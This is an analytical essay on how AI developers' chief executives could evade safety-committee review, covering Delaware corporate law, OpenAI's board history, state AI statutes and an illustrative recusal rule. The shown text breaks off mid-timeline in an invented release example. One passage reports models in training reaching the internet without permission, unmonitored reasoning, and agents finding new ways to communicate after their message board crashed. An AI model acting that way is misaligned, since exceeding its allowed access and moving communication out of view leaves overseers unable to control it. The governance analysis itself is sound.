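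About a week before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would apply to the model. The revised standard no longer required protection against theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic published the change and may have been correcting an unrealistic promise, but it made the change just before it would have had to keep that promise.

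OpenAI's two frameworks show how difficult it can be to tell whether a company has weakened its rules. In its announcement of the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. The texts differ as follows:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
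|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covers major internal agents that substantially advance capability, and requires safeguards during development for Critical models | Mainly covers external deployment, and internal use only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |
| Most dangerous level | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No equivalent halt, but continued development and internal use may be approved if the remaining risk is acceptable |
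| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" use third parties if it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testing is available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Definition of severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident |
| Kinds of risk | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological risks, harmful manipulation and broader loss of control |
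| Amendments | The chief executive or a delegate decides | Material changes go to the SSC "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

The critics are right about internal use and the missing halt, though the older framework's halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified its safeguards. They overstate how strict the older framework is on outside testing, because OpenAI decides whether a deployment warrants it. They also object that the newer framework does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is true of its text, but it refers readers to the older framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployments. The newer framework also counts much smaller disasters as severe and gives the SSC a clearer role in amendments.

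A company could make evasion easier by putting its strictest promises in a voluntary document and more flexible ones in the document that regulators can enforce. OpenAI's clearest promise to stop development appears only in its voluntary framework, not in the newer document it named as its official framework under California's law. Nothing public shows that OpenAI intended this, and the voluntary document came first.

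Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, but the company appears not to have published a new version by late November.

A company could guard against rewriting rules for its own convenience by requiring the committee to approve any amendment that loosens a rule, and by keeping the old rule for models already in testing. People will disagree about what counts as loosening, especially when a revision replaces one strict sentence with several pages of procedure. The SSC's role in the newer framework only partly solves the problem, because receiving an amendment "for oversight" is weaker than approving it, and a company could release a model during the 30 days it has to publish its reasons.

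### Using the model before anyone releases it

A company can benefit from a powerful model long before selling access to it, because staff can use the model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If the committee reviews only releases, the chief executive can obtain these benefits without the committee's approval.

The Hugging Face attack began during this earlier stage. According to Not For Private Gain, models in training had found a way to reach the internet about two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack. OpenAI's monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. Three days after OpenAI rebuilt the crashed server that hosted an improvised message board, the agents found another way to communicate. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

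This looks more like drift than a plan to avoid the committee. Each decision could have seemed like a technical matter for the people on duty to settle, and there was no release to prompt a wider review. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and that it considers training its frontier models without live internet access to be the responsible approach.

A better rule would require approval when a model gains access to the internet, important credentials or a large internal workload, whether or not the company plans to sell it. But there would be so many of these decisions that a committee that tried to approve each one would either delay ordinary research or approve requests without reading them. The committee could set general limits and examine only exceptions, but it would then depend on someone inside the company to recognise and report them.

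### Controlling what the committee learns

Once a decision reaches the committee, the simplest way to influence the result is to withhold information. Delaware judges call a serious version of this "fraud on the board". A director or officer with a material interest hides that interest from the board, or manipulates the process without the other directors' knowledge, when a reasonable director would have wanted to know. The other directors can be honest and independent and still decide on a false basis.

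Mindbody, which sold software to fitness studios, is a recent example. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Stollmeyer, wanted to sell his shares and keep running the business. In 2018 he began talking to Vista, a private equity firm, and helped it get a head start over other bidders. The board did not know the extent of these contacts. Vista bought Mindbody for $36.50 a share.

After a trial, the Court of Chancery found in 2023 that Stollmeyer had tilted the sale towards Vista, and ordered damages of $1 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling against him in 2024, but reversed the finding that Vista had aided his breach. Mindbody had set up a committee to manage the sale, but this did not fix the problem because its members lacked important information.

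A chief executive could evade recusal by hiding a release bonus and a failed safety test from the committee. This could be grounds for a lawsuit under Delaware law, but that would be a weak safeguard for most threshold decisions. The chief executive must have a personal interest that Delaware law recognises, and an ordinary shareholding usually does not qualify. The lawsuit would also come after the event, and would address harm to the company or its stockholders, not to the public.

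The law gives committee members little reason to check what they are told. Under Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers and employees. The same protection applies when they rely on an outside expert chosen with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within the expert's competence.

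This rule is sensible because few directors could repeat a cybersecurity test themselves, and many would refuse to serve if every mistaken report exposed them to damages. It does not protect an officer who gives directors a false report, or directors who know the report is unreliable, since they would not be relying on it in good faith. But a committee that asks no difficult questions may be legally safer than one that finds a warning and ignores it.

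The committee could require the raw results, hear from the testers without their managers, and make a named employee certify that the report omits nothing important. These measures would make lying riskier, but they would be less effective when the report's writer honestly thinks a test is irrelevant and leaves it out, particularly if the committee has no technical staff of its own.

### What OpenAI's board was told in 2022 and 2023

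OpenAI's former directors have said they could not rely on Sam Altman's account of safety approvals. At the time, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before deployment. The journalist Keach Hagey described three relevant episodes in a Wall Street Journal article and a book in 2025.

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors were considering three contentious additions to GPT-4. By Hagey's account, Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

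Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's outside directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

The third episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the joint board's review. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. In recorded testimony played at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, Murati said what Altman had told her was untrue.

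Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Altman replied that he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis of November 2023, also rejected her criticism. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's removal and that his conduct had not required it.

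OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the review's conclusion about the directors' motives does not settle whether Altman had told them the truth about the three approvals. The accusers had reasons to justify the removal, and some of their evidence was second-hand. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In a 2025 deposition, he said that much of its evidence came from Murati and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

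The claim about the three additions to GPT-4 is the most useful for designing a procedure, because documents could prove or disprove it. Altman may have misled the directors, or he may have been careless about a new process in a fast-growing company. Either way, Toner discovered the discrepancy only because she asked for the approvals. A register kept by the approving body and open to every director would have shown it immediately. But a register would not have helped with the test in India, because nobody had sought approval for it.

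### Advisers, deadlines and deputies

A committee can have accurate information and still feel unable to refuse. Grupo México owned about 54% of Southern Peru, a listed copper producer. In 2004 it proposed selling Southern Peru its stake in Minera México, a private mining company, for about $3.1 billion of new Southern Peru shares. Southern Peru appointed a committee of independent directors, which hired reputable advisers.

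Those advisers struggled to value Minera anywhere near the asking price. The committee could have refused the deal, but it looked for assumptions that would make the price seem reasonable and eventually recommended the purchase. In 2011, Leo Strine, then head of the Court of Chancery, held that the committee had a "controlled mindset", treating the controlling stockholder's proposal as the only choice and trying to make it work. He ordered Grupo México and its affiliates to pay about $2 billion, including interest, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the award in 2012.

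A fixed launch date could also narrow what a safety committee considers. If the company has already invited guests, briefed journalists and promised customers access, members may start asking which safeguards can be ready in time instead of whether the date is reasonable.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. An employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners on safety. Even if the tests were adequate, the date would have made it awkward for anyone to ask for another month of testing.

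A company can reduce this pressure by not announcing a release date until the committee has approved the model. It can also require management to present at least one serious alternative, such as a delay or a release to a small group. Competitors' launches will still create deadlines. Managers may also prepare an alternative so unattractive that nobody would choose it, so the committee could ask the safety staff to write the alternative instead.

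The choice of advisers can also favour the conflicted person. When Mindbody was sold, Stollmeyer's preferred investment banker had introduced him to Vista, and the company then hired the banker's firm to advise on the deal. Section 141(e) allows directors to rely on an expert selected "by or on behalf of the corporation", even if the committee did not choose the expert. Letting the committee hire and pay its advisers would help, but few organisations can test the most advanced models. An assessor that wants access to the next model may hesitate to antagonise the company, whoever pays for the current report.

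A recused chief executive may also leave the decision to someone who depends on them. If Altman used his power under OpenAI's framework to designate a deputy whose pay and promotion he controlled, the deputy would know what he wanted without being told.

Elon Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla shows how much influence an executive can have through a subordinate. Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, was a main go-between for Musk and the directors who were supposed to negotiate with him. Maron had been Musk's divorce lawyer. The Court of Chancery found in 2024 that Maron was beholden to Musk, that Musk had largely set the timetable, and that Tesla had not proved the package fair. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy.

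A recusal rule should also exclude people whose jobs depend on the recused executive, at least from making the final decision. This will exclude many of the people who understand the model best. They can still give evidence, but the committee should know that they report to someone with an interest in the outcome.

### Choosing the members and controlling their resources

A recused chief executive can still influence who sits on the committee. Old friends, admirers and directors who hope for another term can serve the executive's interests without being corrupt, and most of them will sincerely regard themselves as independent. Letting other directors or a trust nominate members would help, although they may choose candidates from the same small circle.

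Committees can also lose influence because they lack resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024 that the company repeatedly refused the team's requests and that the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. The team did research and had no power over releases, but management could similarly refuse the requests of a safety committee that had to ask for every analyst or test run.

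A guaranteed budget controlled by the committee would be harder to erode. But the committee would also need access to the company's systems, and managers can delay this access by citing security concerns or a shortage of available engineers, which are sometimes real.

A more direct method is to replace the committee's members. A board can generally do this, or dissolve the committee, unless the charter, the bylaws or a contract prevents it. Under Section 141 of the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without cause. However, if a separate class of stock elected a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Staggered terms can also limit removal. These arrangements protect a committee from a founder's votes, but they would not have been enough to protect OpenAI's board in November 2023.

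### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board (Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) removed Altman as chief executive. Their announcement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company the same day.

The nonprofit's directors had clear legal authority to fire Altman, and no investor could vote them out. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They had personal reasons to support Altman, and many also had a financial reason, because his departure put at risk a planned deal that would let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Sutskever changed his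 mind and signed the letter too.

Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive five days after the board removed him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined. Altman became a director again in March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review.

The board was deciding who should run the company, and its members have given lack of trust as their main reason for dismissing Altman, so the episode was not simply the defeat of a safety committee. The members also weakened their position by explaining so little that employees could not tell whether the accusation was serious. Altman's supporters could reasonably believe that they were saving the company from a badly handled dismissal.

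Even so, the episode shows that directors can have an undisputed right to make a decision and still be unable to uphold it. A safety committee that halted an important release could face a smaller version of the same revolt, particularly if employees were about to sell shares. It could prepare by agreeing in advance how to explain a halt and securing the safety staff's support. Spreading employee share sales over the year might also lower the stakes of any one release. These measures would help little if a competitor were willing to hire everyone who disagreed with the halt.

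Fear of the chief executive can also affect when and how directors receive evidence, whether or not that fear is justified. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had waited until most of the board was not friendly with Altman, and that he had sent his memo to the outside directors by disappearing email because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

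Executives can also influence a committee through the employees who inform it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside organisations or on evidence about its models' safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their objections in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

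Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had taken part in that investigation and was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. The letter argues that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. It asks OpenAI to keep its promises to outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

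The researchers give different accounts of why they were fired. In statements quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive message in an executive's inbox. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had already asked IT staff to remove that access, and she reported the mistake within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to The Information, a technology news site.

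OpenAI rejects their explanation. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that the company gave no more specific cause.

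The public evidence does not settle the matter. Three dismissals at once, with no written reasons, would worry colleagues even if each was justified. But companies often keep such investigations private for legal reasons, and the researchers may not know everything that OpenAI found. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to drop METR, but it signed an agreement with METR in November. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that OpenAI's support for open discussion will persuade employees only if the company sacrifices something to prove it.

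OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI has denied that those concerns led to his dismissal.

For a committee, the effect on other employees may matter more than OpenAI's motive. If the people who run the tests think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly, they will tell the committee less, and the committee will not know what it has missed. A company could require the committee's consent before dismissing anyone who had briefed it in the past year. This rule might protect someone who really had leaked secrets, so the committee would need to see the evidence and decide quickly. It would also have to investigate independently instead of relying on a summary from the managers who wanted the dismissal.

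### Drift and deliberate evasion

Deliberate evasion means that someone knows the committee should decide and either keeps the decision from it or arranges for it to decide on false information. Drift has the same result but comes from habit, haste or a series of reasonable exceptions. An engineer who misunderstood a rule does not deserve the same discipline as an executive who concealed a test, but the distinction matters less for safety because the model goes unreviewed either way.

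Records can help to tell the two apart, but some routes leave better records than others:

| Route | Record it usually leaves | What is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a matter as ordinary business | Often none | The reason nobody told the committee |
| Classifying a model too low | Test results and the advisers' conclusion | Tests that nobody ran |
| Rewriting the framework | The old and new texts | Which model prompted the change |
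| Relying on internal deployment | Access and activity logs | A decision that anyone recognised as important |
| Selective briefing | The report the committee received | Omitted results and spoken assurances |
| Fixing a launch date | Plans, contracts and invitations | Informal pressure on the testers |
| Acting through a subordinate | The formal delegation | Private conversations |
| Dismissing or replacing people | Personnel files and board minutes | The real motive |

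OpenAI promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information. This would make a plainly false classification risky, because many people could notice it. OpenAI does not promise to document what the chief executive tells the group's members in private.

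Some records also disappear by accident. When OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had crashed in July, it wiped the agents' message board, which investigators would have wanted to read. Copying logs to a system that neither the models nor the project's managers can alter would prevent such losses, though storing every conversation could make employees more guarded.

A single incident rarely shows whether someone meant to avoid a review, but a pattern of incidents is more informative. If some models mistakenly get too much scrutiny and others too little, carelessness is a likely explanation. If nearly all the mistakes bring a release forward, and they continue after someone has pointed them out, deliberate evasion becomes more plausible, although ordinary commercial pressure could also produce that pattern.

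The company can act before it finds out why a model was not sent to the committee. Its rule could return any such model to its previous stage until the committee has reviewed it. That would be easy during training but harder after release, when withdrawing the model may disrupt the work of customers who depend on it. The rule would also need an exception for cases where the previous version was less safe.

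## What would make a recusal rule binding?

A recusal rule binds a chief executive only if the chief executive cannot easily change it and somebody else can enforce it. A rule may meet only one of these conditions. A company can rewrite its published safety framework within days, but three American states have passed laws that penalise a large developer for breaking its framework while it is in force. A clause in the company's charter is much harder to change, but it may achieve little if only investors who want the AI system released can sue over it.

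The main instruments, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo, are:

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Management or the board | Often nobody, but a state attorney general if the policy is the company's official safety framework |
| Board resolution | A majority of the board | The board, which can dismiss an officer who ignores it |
| Bylaw | The stockholders, and usually the board too | Stockholders, in court |
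| Contract | The parties, by agreement | The other party |
| Charter provision | The board and the stockholders together | Stockholders, in court |
| Agreement with a public authority | The company and the authority together | The authority |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names, usually an attorney general |

### Policies, resolutions, bylaws and contracts

A published policy or a board resolution is the quickest way to establish a recusal rule. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its 2019 voting rule still exists, and a board that gives a committee power by majority vote can take it back the same way.

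A bylaw can remove the decision from the chief executive's job. Under Section 142 of the Delaware Code, officers have the duties that the bylaws or a board resolution give them, so a bylaw could state that the chief executive has no authority to approve a model above a certain level. The company would then not have to ask the chief executive to step aside for each model. But most large companies let the board amend the bylaws without a stockholder vote, so a board loyal to the chief executive could repeal the rule shortly before a release.

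How binding a contract is depends on the other party. OpenAI's contract with its Foundation gives the SSC an approval right, but the two boards overlap, so largely the same people could agree to an amendment on behalf of both sides. A contract with an insurer or a large customer would be harder to change quietly. Since 2024, Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law has also let a company promise a stockholder that it will get a named person's approval before taking specified actions. The stockholder could sue if the company broke that promise, but could also waive it.

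### What a charter can do

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of a company's affairs "except as may be otherwise provided" in that law or the company's charter. If the charter gives some of the board's powers to other people, those people also take on the duties that go with them. A charter could therefore give the final decision on dangerous models to a trust, or to a panel of experts who are not directors. The experts would probably want protection from damages similar to what directors usually have, since they would be taking on a director's responsibilities.

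OpenAI has used Section 141(a) more narrowly. Its charter leaves safety decisions with the directors but limits what they may consider in making them.

Section 141(d) lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, including on particular matters. Suppose a nine-member board has two safety directors, and the charter gives each of them five votes on threshold decisions and the other seven directors one vote each. Together the safety directors have 10 of the 17 votes, enough to outvote the rest. But if one of them is ill, the other loses by seven votes to five. With eight votes each, either safety director alone could outvote the other seven directors.

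If the charter gives some directors extra votes, the statute's references to a majority of directors mean a majority of votes, not people. Under the default quorum rule, the two safety directors could therefore hold a valid meeting by themselves. They would also keep their extra votes on any committee, unless the company provides otherwise. This arrangement is powerful, so the choice of those two people is very important. A charter could also give the chief executive less than one vote on threshold decisions, but the chief executive could still take part in the discussion.

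The board normally has to propose a charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares have to approve it. A founder with most of the votes and a friendly board could still delete a recusal clause. The company could prevent this by also requiring consent from trustees who hold a separate class of shares and have no financial stake.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General already requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before it amends its Corporate Governance Guidelines. A recusal rule in those guidelines would be harder to repeal than an ordinary board policy, although the overlap between the company's and the Foundation's boards would weaken this protection.

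### Stockholders who could sue

Any stockholder can generally ask a court to enforce a charter clause. But under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders who sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against other interests must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they must own 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

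For a private PBC worth $200 billion, the plaintiffs would need $4 billion of stock. After a listing, they would need only $2 million, so Anthropic's planned listing could open this kind of lawsuit to many more investors. The lawsuit would still be hard to win, because Section 365(b) protects directors. A board that had followed a recusal rule could cite its compliance as evidence that its decision was disinterested, which gives directors a selfish reason to follow the rule.

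A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. Its charter or bylaws can require it to report more often, make the reports public, or obtain certification from an outside body. A company could record each recusal in these reports, which would give stockholders evidence they might otherwise struggle to get.

The larger problem is that few stockholders have a reason to sue over a release that makes them money. The exceptions are some diversified funds and activists who bought shares so that they could sue.

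### The board's duty of oversight

Directors can also be liable for failing to oversee the company. This duty is named after *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings. Stockholders usually sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. The stockholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and judges dismiss most of these claims.

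*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an exception that directly concerns safety. Three people died in a 2015 listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. According to the complaint, the company's board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no procedure requiring managers to pass on alarming test results. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, reasoning that managers' steps to comply with food regulations did not show that the directors had tried to oversee the company's most important risk.

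The court also ruled that one Blue Bell director could not impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive. He owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped get a college building named after the director. A recusal rule that covered only financial interests would miss a tie like this.

If an AI developer's board had never arranged to hear about dangerous test results, it would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's board. Delaware judges are more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring lawbreaking than for taking business risks, so it matters whether a safety framework has legal force. State laws now require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework includes a recusal rule, a board that doesn't try to find out whether the chief executive follows it is neglecting a legal obligation as well as a company policy.

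Even so, *Marchand* requires a board to make an effort, not to achieve a good result. A board that created a weak safety committee and kept minutes of its meetings would probably be safe from this kind of claim.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware do not depend on a stockholder's willingness to sue. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes over the California memorandum. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of certain major changes, such as a change of control or mission, and the office can hire experts to review them at the Foundation's expense.

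The memorandum protects the SSC less strongly. The Foundation must give "advance notice" of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period and gives the attorney general no express right to refuse the change. He could still argue in court that OpenAI had promised to preserve the committee's power to halt releases. That argument seems strong, because the memorandum says the committee "will continue to have" this power.

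The California memorandum gives the state's attorney general no recusal rule to enforce and sets no fixed penalty for a breach. Delaware's attorney general can also act for the Foundation's beneficiaries, but neither office has to bring a case, and members of the public have no rights under the memorandum. Both attorneys general are elected, so a successor may have different priorities.

### What state laws require

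The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally, and what governance practices inside the company ensure these reviews happen.

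SB 53's rules for frameworks require neither independence nor recusal. A framework could give every decision to a chief executive with a billion-dollar shareholding, and the company would comply as long as it followed the framework and met the law's other requirements. But if the company puts a recusal rule in its framework and then breaks it, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty.

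The penalty is small. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In the earlier example of a $200 billion developer, a successful early release added $6 billion to the company's value, 6,000 times the maximum penalty. The law's whistleblower protection may be more useful. A safety employee who saw a supposedly recused chief executive lobbying the committee could report this to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law.

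SB 53 also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep recusal rules out of the framework or make them vague, because the company can be penalised for breaking a precise promise but not for leaving it out. The company may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's law is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would clarify it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the resulting amendments brought it closer to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their internal governance "in detail" and to follow their frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek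 penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private citizens no right to sue, and it doesn't require independent decision-makers or recusal.

The RAISE Act requires developers to tell the state who owns them. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, but a publicly traded one has to name only those who own 50% or more. A publicly traded developer would not have to name a chief executive who owned 20% of it. The disclosure also omits bonuses and stakes in suppliers, so it would be of little help in deciding who should withdraw.

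Illinois goes furthest of the three states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 7 July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and its independent audit requirement takes effect a year later. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or tying the auditor's pay to the findings. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls every year, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

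The Illinois bill has no recusal rule. It requires the auditor to be independent, but it doesn't require this of the person who makes the decision. If a company's own framework includes a recusal rule, an auditor could still report that the chief executive had ignored it. Because the company must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, the audit may deter evasion better than the penalties do.

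### The EU code and the White House Accord

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers governance more fully than any of the state laws. A company can meet that part of the code by, among other steps, assigning oversight of severe risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. It must also assign monitoring of those risks to at least one executive who does not run research or product development. Staff who assess risks should be independent enough to do so without bias.

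This separation of jobs is the closest any of these rules comes to recusal, because it stops the head of a product from also monitoring its dangers. But the code does not require the chief executive to withdraw from a release decision, and the executive who monitors risks may still own shares. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, which is large enough to influence a launch. However, a company may comply with the act without following the code.

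The White House Accord of September 2026 includes a board committee, internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The external auditor provides some independence, but the reported terms do not specify whether committee members must be independent, and they do not include recusal. Because the accord is not legally enforceable, the main consequence for a company that appointed its chief executive to the committee would probably be embarrassment.

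### A mandatory safety committee

A legislature could require more. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that states amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee. The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and hold management to the framework. The paper suggests that the National Venture Capital Association could keep a list of suitable candidates.

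The proposal sensibly starts from the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies, which boards, lawyers and investors already understand. But the federal rule it cites mainly requires companies to disclose their arrangements. The stricter requirements come from stock exchange rules and, for audit committees, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars audit committee members from taking consulting fees from the company, puts the committee directly in charge of overseeing the outside auditor, and lets it hire its own advisers at the company's expense. A safety committee with the same powers would have the resources that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received.

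Fan and Nguyen admit that their proposal would be expensive for startups that need their money to build models, but argue that safety is important enough to justify the cost. Their argument is convincing for a company spending billions on computing, but less so for one with 20 employees. A revenue threshold like California's would solve most of this problem.

A harder objection is that the proposal gives the committee a large role in compliance but no explicit power to approve or stop a release, and does not require the chief executive to withdraw from the decision. The committee could write an excellent framework and still have no clear way to stop the chief executive from interpreting it loosely. Independent directors may also own stock, and a list of candidates kept by the venture capital industry's trade association might favour people whom investors like.

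A developer could escape a Delaware-only rule by reincorporating elsewhere. A federal law, or a state law covering every developer that does business in the state, would be harder to avoid, though companies might challenge a state's power to regulate the boards of corporations formed outside it.

Some critics doubt that any arrangement of this kind is enough. Another analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". Their doubt is well founded if directors depend on management for information and can lose their seats for refusing a release. It applies less to a committee that is required by law and has its own budget and a veto, but nobody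 has tried that for AI.

### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an illustration and does not come from any company or statute. It combines the safeguards discussed so far and is short enough for directors to remember.

1. The safety committee must approve a model before the company releases it, gives it internet access or uses it widely inside the company, if the model has scored at least 90% of the threshold on any test for dangerous capabilities. The same applies if a safety employee or committee member states in writing that the model may have reached the threshold. If anyone disputes that this paragraph applies, it applies unless three committee members decide otherwise.
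2. Within one day, everyone who will advise or vote must disclose any shares, options or bonuses linked to the company, and any interest in its suppliers, customers or competitors. They must include the interests of close family. A committee member with any of these interests may not vote.
3. The chief executive, and anyone whose job or pay the chief executive controls, may give evidence but must leave before the committee deliberates. Until it decides, they may contact members about the model only at a meeting or in writing to the whole committee.
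4. Members may see the raw test results and may question the company's testers and outside evaluators without managers present.
5. The committee has four members and two alternates. Three must attend, and approval needs three votes. If a member proves to be conflicted, that member's vote does not count and an alternate takes the seat.
6. The committee has 14 days to decide after it receives a complete file. It judges whether the file is complete.
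7. If the committee misses the deadline, the other disinterested directors have seven days to decide. The model stays at its current stage until one of the two bodies approves the next.
8. The chief executive, the head of safety or any committee member may stop a test, training run or release immediately. Only the committee may allow it to restart.
9. The committee gives the board written reasons within five days of its decision, including any dissent. Within 30 days it publishes a summary that names who decided and who withdrew.

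The chief executive could still refuse a release that the committee had approved. The company might put the first, third and seventh paragraphs in its charter and the rest in its bylaws, where the numbers would be easier to change. Copying the whole rule into its safety framework would let state attorneys general enforce it as well.

### An invented release

Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary developer, wants to release a model called L4 on Day 21. The threshold on its cybersecurity test is 100 points, so a score of 90 triggers the rule.

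| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | L4 scores 92. The head of safety tells the committee, and L4 stays in restricted testing. |
| 1 | The chief executive discloses 2% of Larkfield's stock and a stake in its main data-centre supplier. The committee members report no interests. |
| 3 | Staff deliver the file, but it lacks the results of 40 of the 200 test runs. The committee declares it incomplete. |
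| 5 | The missing results arrive. The committee now has until Day 19. |
| 6 | Members question the testers and an outside evaluator with no managers present. The evaluator thinks the test runs stopped too early. |
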